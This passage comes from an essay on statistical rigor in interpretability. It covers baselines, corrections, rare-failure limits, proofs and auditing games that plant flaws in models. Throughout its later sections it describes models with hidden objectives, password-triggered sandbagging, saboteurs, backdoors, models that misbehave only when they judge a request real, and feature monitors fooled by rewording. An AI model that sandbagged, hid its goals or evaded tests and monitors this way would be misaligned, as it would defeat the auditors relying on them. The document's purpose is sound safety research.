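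The same graph should include a null baseline, because even a high score can be meaningless without one. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) gives the example of a neuron that CLIP-Dissect labelled "restaurants". The neuron reached at least 80% of its maximum activation on 55% of restaurant pictures, but also on 59% of other pictures. Another neuron, labelled "dresser", reached that level on 95% of dresser pictures and 66% of others. That label tells us something about the neuron, but much less than we would think from the 95% alone.

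For methods that score a whole network or layer, the baseline can be a randomised network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to pictures of people. The paper proposes running the same interpretability method on a trained network and on many randomised copies, then calculating

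p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of randomised copies)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1 ÷ 21, or 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing would, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomised copies.

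The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the words and survives passing through random layers. Guessing is the right baseline for testing whether a layer contains some information, but a random network is a better baseline for testing whether training added anything.

A null baseline also gives a rough correction for a count claim. If 40% of a trained network's units pass a cutoff and 10% of a randomised network's units do, about a quarter of the trained network's passing units could have passed by chance. Comparing the two curves at every cutoff shows where the gap between them is largest. The correction may be too large if some of the randomised network's units respond consistently to particular words, as they did in the experiments by Heap and colleagues.

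### Correcting for many labels and units

The dead salmon seemed to respond because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. A search for the best label for a neuron has the same problem.

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* tests each label for statistical significance. Its score, AUC, is the probability that a random picture with a concept activates the neuron more than a random picture without it, so 0.5 is chance. The Mann–Whitney test then gives a p-value, the probability of a score at least this far from 0.5 if the neuron did not respond to the concept. For one neuron, a poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while the labels chosen by the method had p-values below 0.005.

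This improves on a bare cutoff, but the paper's usual significance level of 0.05 is too lenient when the label is chosen as the best of many. One of its experiments used 1,473 candidate labels. For a neuron that responds to none of them, about 74 labels would pass at 0.05 by chance, and about 7 would pass at 0.005.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. This table shows what that means for a concept that appears in 50 of 50,000 pictures, using the normal approximation to the test:

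| Tests | Required p-value | AUC needed |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 1,473 labels | 0.000034 | 0.67 |
| 1,473 labels for each of 512 neurons | 0.000000066 | 0.72 |

The last row keeps the chance of even one false label in the whole layer below 5%. That is stricter than necessary for a claim about how many neurons are understood, since a few false labels among hundreds of neurons barely change the percentage. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false labels among those that pass, is usually a better choice for such claims.

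A label can be statistically significant and still describe a neuron poorly, and neither correction changes that. For a concept that appears in 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures, an AUC of 0.51 is significant at the 0.05 level. The neuron's response to the concept is probably real, but the label is almost useless for predicting when the neuron will be active. Researchers should report the score as well as the p-value.

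Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, include the number of labels directly in a margin of error. For IoU, the margin is

√(ln(2K ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

where K is the number of candidate labels, δ is the accepted chance that any of the scores falls outside its margin, and n is the number of inputs on which the neuron is active, the concept is present, or both. With δ at 5%, a margin of 0.05 takes about 740 such inputs for one label and about 2,200 for 1,197 labels, the number in Network Dissection's library. The correction is fairly cheap because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of labels.

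However, reducing the margin to 0.01, which would be enough to tell an IoU of 0.05 from the cutoff of 0.04, would take about 54,000 such inputs per label. The formula assumes the worst case, and low scores vary less than that. But it also requires independent inputs, so Network Dissection could not reach 54,000 by counting neighbouring pixels separately.

### Intervals for shares, labels and circuits

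A percentage estimated from a sample of units should be reported with a confidence interval. If 70 of 100 randomly chosen units pass, the 95% interval for the whole layer is about 60% to 78%. Scoring every unit, as OpenAI did, removes this source of error, but each score still has some error because it depends on a sample of inputs.

Intervals can also show which differences could be due to chance. Oikarinen and Weng's average ratings for the ResNet-18 are based on 50 neurons per layer, which gives margins of error of at most 0.14 in the fourth layer and 0.13 in the fifth. The rise from 0.41 to 0.70 between those layers is therefore too large to be explained by the choice of neurons, but the difference between 0.64 in the third layer and 0.70 in the fifth could easily be chance.

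A label can have something like an interval too. Yan and colleagues resample the test pictures 100 times, with some pictures appearing more than once and others left out, and find the best label each time. They then take labels in order of frequency, starting with the most common, until these account for at least 95 of the 100 results. If "bird" was the best label 60 times and "feather" 36 times, the neuron would get both labels.

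In Yan and colleagues' examples, Network Dissection's labels changed less between resamples than CLIP-Dissect's, which were more varied and more abstract. The researchers also derive a guarantee that the set contains the right label, but it holds only if that label is among the candidates and its true score exceeds every other candidate's by a fixed margin. A stable label can therefore still be wrong if the candidates don't include the right one.

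Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested automatic methods for finding circuits by repeating the search on 100 resampled datasets for three tasks and three language models. On average, two circuits for the same task had an IoU (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) of 0.56. If the circuits were the same size, about 72% of the connections in one would also be in the other. The circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs on average.

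The choice of settings could matter even more. In one model, a circuit found with different settings had an IoU of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit for the task. The experiments covered one family of methods. They also counted every connection equally, so a small core of important connections could be more stable than these figures suggest.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap under resampling, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if that average is above 0.8. They acknowledge that this is another cutoff without a derivation. Their own average for reworded prompts was 0.799, just below it. The overlap itself is more informative than a label of "stable" or "unstable".

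More data will not help when several explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example. A network's input is either on or off, and the network copies it to two parts, A and B. The output is on if either part is on. A circuit containing only A gives the same output as the full network, and so does one containing only B, so both have a faithfulness of 100% however many inputs the researcher tests.

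A researcher can separate them with a different experiment, by forcing A on while the input is off. The full network's output then turns on, but the output of a circuit containing only B stays off. Until someone runs that experiment, the researcher can report that either part is enough, but not that one of them is the mechanism.

### Fresh inputs, weights and a fixed cutoff

Oikarinen and colleagues advise scoring a description on different data from those used to write it. The published score should also come from data that were not used to choose between descriptions. Suppose that 25 descriptions of a neuron are equally good, each with a true score of 0.5, and that independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects each measurement. The highest of the 25 measured scores will be about 0.7 on average, but the description that received it will average 0.5 on fresh inputs.

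Researchers should also report a share weighted by effect:

weighted share = total effect of the units that pass ÷ total effect of all units

Weighting units by their ablation effect prevents thousands of unimportant units from dominating the result. But the weights have the same problems as ablation, and they also vary between inputs. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. The unweighted share is still worth publishing, since a unit with little average effect may matter a great deal on a few inputs.

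Finally, researchers should fix the main cutoff before looking at the results. Suppose they compare 100 units from each of two networks whose scores follow the same distribution. At a cutoff fixed in the middle of the distribution, the shares of units that pass will differ by 14 percentage points or more about 5% of the time. If the researchers instead pick the cutoff that gives the largest difference, they will find one that large about 28% of the time. Publishing the full curves reduces this problem, because readers can see whether the difference exists only near the chosen cutoff.

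Applying these rules to every early experiment would be excessive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to find hypotheses rather than test them. It also argues that the checks need not take much computation, because rotating a layer or shuffling the labels does not require training a new model.

### When a decision needs a cutoff

Some uses still require a cutoff even when the full distribution is published. Someone who wants to edit a model, or to choose which features to inspect by hand, has to accept some descriptions and reject others. They can set the cutoff by comparing the harm of accepting a wrong description with the harm of rejecting a correct one.

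Let F be the cost of accepting a wrong description and M the cost of rejecting a right one. If a description has a probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × M. Accepting is cheaper when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

| Cost of accepting a wrong description, compared with rejecting a right one | Accept if the probability of being right is above |
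|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 20% |
| The same | 50% |
| 9 times as much | 90% |
| 99 times as much | 99% |

A researcher looking for features to study further might use the first row, since a wrong description wastes only a few minutes. Someone who plans to switch off a feature in a model that the public uses might need the third or fourth.

The next step is to convert the probability into a score by carefully checking a sample of descriptions across the whole range of scores. If 50% of descriptions with scores near 0.4 are right, and 90% of those with scores near 0.8 are, then the cutoff is 0.4 for the second row and 0.8 for the third. As with CLIP-Dissect, the cutoff should be based on the accuracy of descriptions with scores close to it, not of all those above it.

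Sometimes the check will show that no cutoff on the score works. Among GPT-2 XL neurons with scores of at least 0.8, Huang and colleagues found no sign that higher-scoring descriptions were more reliable. Someone who needed descriptions that were 90% likely to be right would have needed a better scoring method, because raising the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.9 would probably not have helped.

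## Why an average score cannot rule out a rare failure

A good cutoff can make individual descriptions more reliable, but a claim that a model is safe needs either a limit on how often a harmful behaviour occurs or a statement of the conditions under which it cannot occur. Examples are "the model gives usable instructions for a weapon in fewer than one in a million requests" and "the model never sends money without a person's approval".

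The limit on the failure rate has to be very low if many people use the model. At 100 million requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about 100 failures a day. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that large-scale use can make low-probability events certain to happen eventually.

### What 99.99% can leave out

Loss based on natural logarithms is measured in nats. If an explanation's loss on a token is 10 nats higher than the intact model's, the explanation gives that token a probability about 22,000 times lower, so it has missed something important there.

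Suppose that a model has a harmful behaviour on one token in a million, and that replacing a layer with its explanation costs 10 nats each time. The average loss rises by

10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats

If the layer contributes 1 nat, this is 0.001% of its contribution. An explanation that missed the behaviour completely and got everything else right would recover 99.999% of the loss. A score of 99.99% leaves room for ten such behaviours. If all of the unrecovered loss came from 10-nat failures, they could be this common:

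| Loss recovered | Unrecovered loss | Tokens with a 10-nat failure |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 0.21 nats | 1 in 48 |
| 99% | 0.01 nats | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 nats | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99.999% | 0.00001 nats | 1 in 1 million |

Even these limits are too optimistic. An explanation can happen to predict some tokens better than the model does, and in the average those gains offset its losses on other tokens. The average is also hard to measure this precisely. If the difference in loss between the explanation and the model has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across tokens, measuring its average to within 0.00001 nats takes about 10 billion tokens. A test on a million tokens has a 37% chance of containing no instances of the behaviour.

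Sorting the tokens by error would help, since a 10-nat error is easy to see in the list even if it barely changes the average. But this works only if the behaviour occurs in the test data.

Researchers also have good reason to leave rare behaviours out of an explanation. The online essay *Dmitry's Koan* argues that people can interpret a network only at a given level of precision. A large model memorises so many details, such as a quotation from an obscure story that appears a few dozen times in its training data, that an explanation covering them all would be unmanageable. But a hidden rule such as "if this phrase appears, add a security hole to the code" can be just as rare as the quotation. An explanation precise enough only for common behaviour will probably omit both.

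### A model that misbehaves only when it matters

A debate on AI safety forums starts from a worse case, in which the harmful behaviour never appears in the test data. Suppose a very capable model acts as a helpful assistant in every situation except those in which it could seize power. The explanation "this model acts as a helpful assistant" then accounts for 100% of the loss on every test, but the model is still dangerous. The explanation would make people safe only if they ran it in place of the model. The percentage could guarantee safety only if it covered the inputs that matter, and nobody knows in advance which those are.

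Defenders of the measure reply that it is meant to track scientific progress. Nobody can write a program by hand that does what a language model does, so accounting for most of a model's loss in terms people understand would be a major achievement. They also point out that "acts as a helpful assistant" describes behaviour, while interpretability aims to describe internal steps. If a model is waiting for a chance to seize power, one of those steps is checking whether the chance has come. A model with such plans would probably think about them on a sizeable fraction of ordinary inputs. An explanation that covered 99.9% of the loss, and that researchers had validated against the model's internals, would probably reveal those plans, along with almost everything else of interest that the model learned in training.

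The defenders concede that the last 0.1% could contain the crucial part, or that someone could have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour with a secret trigger. The critic first claimed that the percentage is not a good measure, but later claimed only that it is not enough for a guarantee.

The reply is convincing for a model whose plans affect much of what it does, but weak for a backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears. It also depends heavily on what "validated" means. A check that always returns "not yet" does not change the model's output, so an explanation can omit it without losing accuracy. Only a test that compares the internal steps would catch the omission, and the published figures for loss recovered do not come from such a test.

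### How many tests a limit needs

Testing a model directly can give a limit without any interpretability. If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on the failure rate at the usual 95% level of confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded up from 2.996.

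| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n. A sample with no failures puts a limit on the true rate but doesn't give an estimate of it. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when the true probability is far below 1 ÷ n, the sample will almost always contain no failures, whether that probability is 1 in 10 billion or 10 billion times smaller.

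The trials have to be independent. Three million slight rewordings of the same 100 requests are closer to 100 independent trials than to three million. For an AI agent that works on a task for hours, one trial is a whole task, so running three million may cost too much.

### When the tests differ from real use

The limit applies only to the conditions the trials came from. Suppose a certain phrase makes a model fail and appears in 1 in 100 million test requests. Three million tests have only a 3% chance of including it. If people then learn of the phrase and 1 in 1,000 real requests contains it, the failure rate will be 1,000 times higher than the limit from the tests. Wu and Hilton warn that such shifts can make rare failures much more likely, especially when people choose the inputs deliberately, as with "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

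A model that can recognise tests causes the same problem even if people's requests don't change. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 in 1,000 requests that it classifies as real, and never on those it classifies as tests. If it misclassifies 1 in 10,000 tests as real, it will fail on 1 in 10 million tests, and three million tests have a 74% chance of finding no failures. If it classifies half of real requests as real, it will fail on 1 in 2,000 real requests. Researchers who found no failures would report an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate, but the true rate in real use would be 500 times higher. If the model recognised every test, running more tests would not reveal the failure.

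### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some researchers are trying to estimate the probability of a failure without waiting for it to happen. Wu and Hilton estimated how often language models of one, two and four layers would predict a particular token when given random strings from simple sources, such as Spanish text or computer code. The chosen tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which Wu and Hilton measured by running each model 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could use only as much compute as 65,536 runs of the model.

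Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's activations or outputs and extends it to values outside the sample. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But Parulekar and Liu found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no input that produces the token, and then its estimate is zero.

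Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if each of six steps has a one in ten chance of following from the last, the whole series has a probability of one in a million. On the models with one and four layers, this method was more accurate than the best extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The extrapolation method tended to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit.

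In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) used a network's parameters, without sample inputs, to calculate how the averages, spread and finer statistics of its activations change from layer to layer. With about as much compute as 5,695 ordinary runs, they estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with an error of under 30%. Ordinary sampling with that much compute does worse than always guessing zero. However, the networks had random parameters, and the method has no good guarantees for trained networks.

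These methods all produce estimates rather than guaranteed limits. They also require exact definitions of the failure and the range of inputs. A failure such as "the answer helps a criminal" is harder to define exactly than "the next token is X."

### Proofs built from explanations

A mathematical proof can give a limit that does not depend on a sample. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of small transformers to prove a minimum accuracy for each one. They trained 151 one-layer models, each with a single attention head and no neurons, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

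There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by trying them all, without anyone understanding how the model works. A real language model has far too many possible inputs for this.

Understanding how the models work makes a shorter proof possible. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies the numbers it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so Gross and colleagues needed to check only the least favourable order. They also proved that if a model is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it is right on every input that combines them. This reduced the number of cases from roughly 64⁴ to roughly 64³. To reduce it further, they grouped all numbers well below the largest and assumed the worst case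 for that group.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved minimum accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the path that bypasses attention | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

For anything the explanation leaves out, a proof has to allow for the value that would hurt accuracy most, whereas mean ablation would use an average value. This is why the shorter proofs give weaker limits. The models that matched the simplified explanation more closely tended to get stronger limits from proofs of the same length.

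A proved accuracy of 95.3% is still an average over inputs, so it allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers, although the typical model gave only about 13,000. Ruling out a failure on one input in a million would require a proved accuracy above 99.9999%. In principle, researchers could use the same approach to prove a limit on any behaviour they can define formally, including a harmful one.

In AXRP's *40* (2025), a podcast interview with Jason Gross, host Daniel Filan distinguishes between wanting such proofs to measure how good an explanation is and wanting them to establish facts about neural networks. So far, the proofs have been more useful for measuring explanations.

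In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects, and every network did so perfectly. They then used their explanation of the networks to prove a minimum accuracy for each one, which took about a third as long as trying every input. The proven minimum was at least 95% for 45 of the networks but 0% for about half, so the average of 50.4% describes hardly any of them. Proofs based on an earlier explanation gave 0% every time.

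A result of 0% does not show that an explanation is wrong, since the researchers' assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. But it gave them a reason to look again, and many of the networks with poor results did not fit the explanation. The experiments used to test the earlier explanation, which change a network's activations, had been less informative. They supported the same conclusion when the researchers repeated them on a network that the explanation could not possibly fit.

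### Why the limits weaken in larger models

Neurons make proofs harder. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. The researchers found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve with rectangles. The approximation was off by 3–5%, but the lowest limit on the error they could prove without trying every input was 48–70%. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, so the errors partly cancel out, but the researchers had no quick way to calculate by how much.

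Each further layer can magnify the errors from the one before. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses the rule

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after 20 layers is over 10,000. The real error may be tiny, but proving that requires knowing why the errors don't build up.

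The same study outlines how to build proofs automatically from the features of a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but copies many layers with one set of features. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the resulting limits were too weak to be useful for the whole model and worked only within a single block of neurons. Part of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron, and training the crosscoder to avoid this overlap made its features easier to treat separately. With only the strongest feature kept at each neuron in one layer, this crosscoder's copy retained 63% of its loss-recovered score, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

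Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved upper limits on the error in an SAE's copy of activations in larger language models, one layer at a time. Each limit holds across a range of activations built from rewordings of a sentence. For one layer of GPT-2, special training reduced this limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proven to stay active when the wording changed. More may stay active in practice. Some of the changes also reflect the model itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time.

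The instability matters for anyone who uses features to monitor a model. In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, the main features for a request were about growing a pathogen, but after a slight rewording they were about workplace culture. A monitor that relied on these features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one. The proved limits would not prevent this, because they do not yet combine into a guarantee for the whole model.

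*BlockCert* (2025) combines errors across layers using a theorem that a proof-checking program has verified, and applies it to the small language model TinyLlama. But it measures each layer's error rather than proving a limit on it, so the conclusion could fail on inputs where the errors are larger than those measured. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) makes narrower claims about small circuits. A program either confirms that a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple rule on every input in a stated range, or finds an input where they differ. The guarantee does not apply to inputs outside that range or to the rest of the model.

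## Measuring whether interpretability finds planted problems

Guarantees for large models are not yet possible, but researchers can test interpretability on models with known flaws. One group trains a flaw into a model, and another group looks for it. With enough models, such tests give a detection rate, the share of flawed models that the investigators flag, and a false-alarm rate, the share of sound models that they flag.

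The rates at which interpretability tools find planted problems are closer to what people want to know about safety than any percentage of neurons or loss explained. But most published tests have used only a few models, and tools that look inside a model have often done no better than carefully questioning it.

### The 2025 auditing game

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes and reuses an "auditing game" that Anthropic ran in 2025 on a model with a hidden objective. Many language models learn from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers during training. Anthropic trained its model on invented documents about a fake University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further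 training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. To win, investigators had to find the common cause of these behaviors, not just individual behaviors such as adding chocolate to recipes.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the planted flaw. Amodei writes that some teams used interpretability tools productively. But with only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%, and the game tested only one flaw. It also included no unflawed models, so it could not measure false alarms.

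### Replacing the teams with AI agents

People cannot play the same game twice, because they already know the answer. For *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic therefore gave the task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single run won 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. Extra attempts alone could explain that rise, since four independent runs would have a 43% chance of at least one win.

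Interpretability tools and the data search were both important for winning. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the sparse autoencoder helped only when its training data included the documents about the fake study. It may have helped mainly by finding the incriminating text.

A new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The rebuilt activations explained 60–80% of the variance in the originals. Unlike the SAE scores, this figure comes from descriptions that people can read, but the descriptions sometimes contain false details.

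Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and less than 3% of the time without one. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on general text did not help. When agents could search the documents about the fake study, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

The definition of a win also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. The change is reasonable, but it favours a tool that reads internals and could account for part of the gap.

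### Fifty-six models with fourteen flaws

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They planted each one in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. This made 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools:

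| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that makes the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

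The three helpers in the middle rows do not use the model's internals. Interpretability tools beat plain chat on some models, but they did not beat the best of these helpers. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by three to four percentage points.

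One of the better results for SAEs was on a model that opposed AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE, whose features pointed it towards questions about AI policy. But with two of the helpers, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

A run counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right. If each guess was based on common AI flaws and had an independent 5% chance of being right by luck, a run would succeed about 40% of the time. A useful null baseline would be ten guesses from an agent that had never seen the model.

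The results are also less precise than they look, because each tool's 896 runs cover only 14 behaviours. The margin of error on 35.5% would be about 3 percentage points if all the runs were independent, and about 25 points if every run on the same behaviour had the same result. The true margin for new behaviours is somewhere in between.

### Tests that include sound models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also tested for false alarms in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute trained two models to do worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained three harmless models, and could give any of the five models distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

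After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. In another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they got two of the five right. Calling every model harmless would have got three right but caught no sandbaggers.

Probes on the models' activations correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered them. Training on one correct answer from the test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made it less useful for detecting sandbagging than for reversing it. Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate detection rates. Catching one sandbagger out of two gives a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 99% for the detection rate.

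Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a better result with an easier problem in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without teaching them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. One person, working with an automated auditor, classified all five correctly within two hours. Guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time.

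That success came from reading conversations, not from interpretability. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had flagged clear examples from the other two, but these got lost among thousands of conversations. The person found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. As with loss recovered, the average hid the rare cases that mattered most.

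### When a 90% detection rate gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a method flags 90% of flawed models and 5% of sound ones, and that 1% of models are flawed. Among 10,000 models, 100 are flawed, and the method flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound models, or 495. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, about 15%, are flawed.

In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the share of models that are flawed, then

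share of alarms that are right = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

With the same method, this gives:

| Share of models that are flawed | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 60%, as in the test by Treutlein and colleagues | 96% |

A method can therefore look very reliable in a game and still produce mostly false alarms in practice. It can still be useful, because an alarm raises the probability of a flaw from 1% to 15%, which could justify a closer look, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.1%. These figures assume that 1% of models are flawed, but nobody knows the real share.

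The 90% is also uncertain if it comes from only a few models:

| Planted flaws found | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Finding all ten flaws would not be conclusive either. By the 3/n rule, a method must find about 300 planted flaws without a miss before we can conclude that it misses fewer than 1% of flaws.

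The number of sound models tested matters just as much. If the false-alarm rate is fixed at 5%, the interval around nine flaws found in ten puts the share of correct alarms between 10% and 17%. But if the 5% came from one false alarm among 20 sound models, the interval for that rate would run from about 0.1% to 25%. The share of correct alarms could then be anywhere from 4% to 88%, and testing more flawed models alone would not narrow that range.

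### Are planted flaws easier to find?

All these calculations assume that investigators would find natural flaws as often as planted ones. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give a strong reason to doubt this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then trained 96 more models to imitate the answers of models with the quirks.

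An investigator used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The success rate depended heavily on how a model had got its quirk:

| How the model got the quirk | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk built into one stage of the model's ordinary training | 10.8% |
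| Imitating a directly trained model | 16.3% |

The low figure in the middle row is worrying because that method is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. These tests were also relatively easy, since the best results generally came from comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which an auditor looking for a natural flaw may not have. But the models had only about a billion parameters each, and three harmless quirks may not represent dangerous flaws.

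Other planted flaws could be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers directly, so the models did not have to reason about when to underperform. A model that developed sandbagging by itself might do that reasoning in writing, where people could read it.

Investigators in most of these games also know there is something to find, so they can keep looking until they find it and dismiss explanations that seem too ordinary. An auditor of a real model has to decide when to stop without knowing whether the model has a flaw.

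In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for strange behaviour that models already had, rather than planting flaws, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

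An AI agent then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. It always saw the original conversation, and in some tests it could also use activation oracles, an NLA or an SAE. None of the three tools improved its predictions, although all had helped in earlier tests with planted flaws. The result was the same with agents from three companies.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted flaws are easier to find because they leave the activations with concepts unrelated to the conversation. Something in the prompt usually causes a natural mistake. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. The connection was explicit in NLA descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

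This is good evidence against assuming that success with planted flaws carries over, but the study did not directly test whether interpretability can find hidden objectives. Someone could check the cause of every behaviour in the study by editing the prompt, whereas interpretability would be most valuable where no such check exists.

### How reliable could interpretability become?

Amodei begins his case for optimism about interpretability by arguing against relying on a model to say whether it is deceptive. He compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, because the answer is least reliable when it matters most. In April 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

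Anthropic's nearer goal, to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, does not include a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Finding 51% of problems would count as "most", but guaranteeing safety would require finding far more. None of the tests above shows interpretability tools finding even 51% of a varied set of flaws that investigators could not find by other means.

A more cautious view is that questioning a model is unreliable but interpretability has equally serious problems. Researchers have no list of a model's true mechanisms to check their explanations against, their tools miss things, and a clever model might learn to hide its reasoning from those tools. Failing to find a deceptive mechanism would therefore prove little, although finding one would be informative. People who hold this view still want interpretability as one of several layers of protection. Probes can screen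 a model's activity with little computation, and researchers can use other tools to come up with explanations for strange behaviour, then test them by separate methods.

An extra layer of testing helps only if it catches flaws that the other layers miss. Suppose that questioning misses 30% of flaws and an interpretability tool misses 60%. If their misses are independent, the two together miss 18%. If the tool finds only flaws that questioning also finds, they still miss 30%. The *AuditBench* results show that adding a tool can do worse than questioning alone, because its misleading output can distract an investigator from asking better questions.

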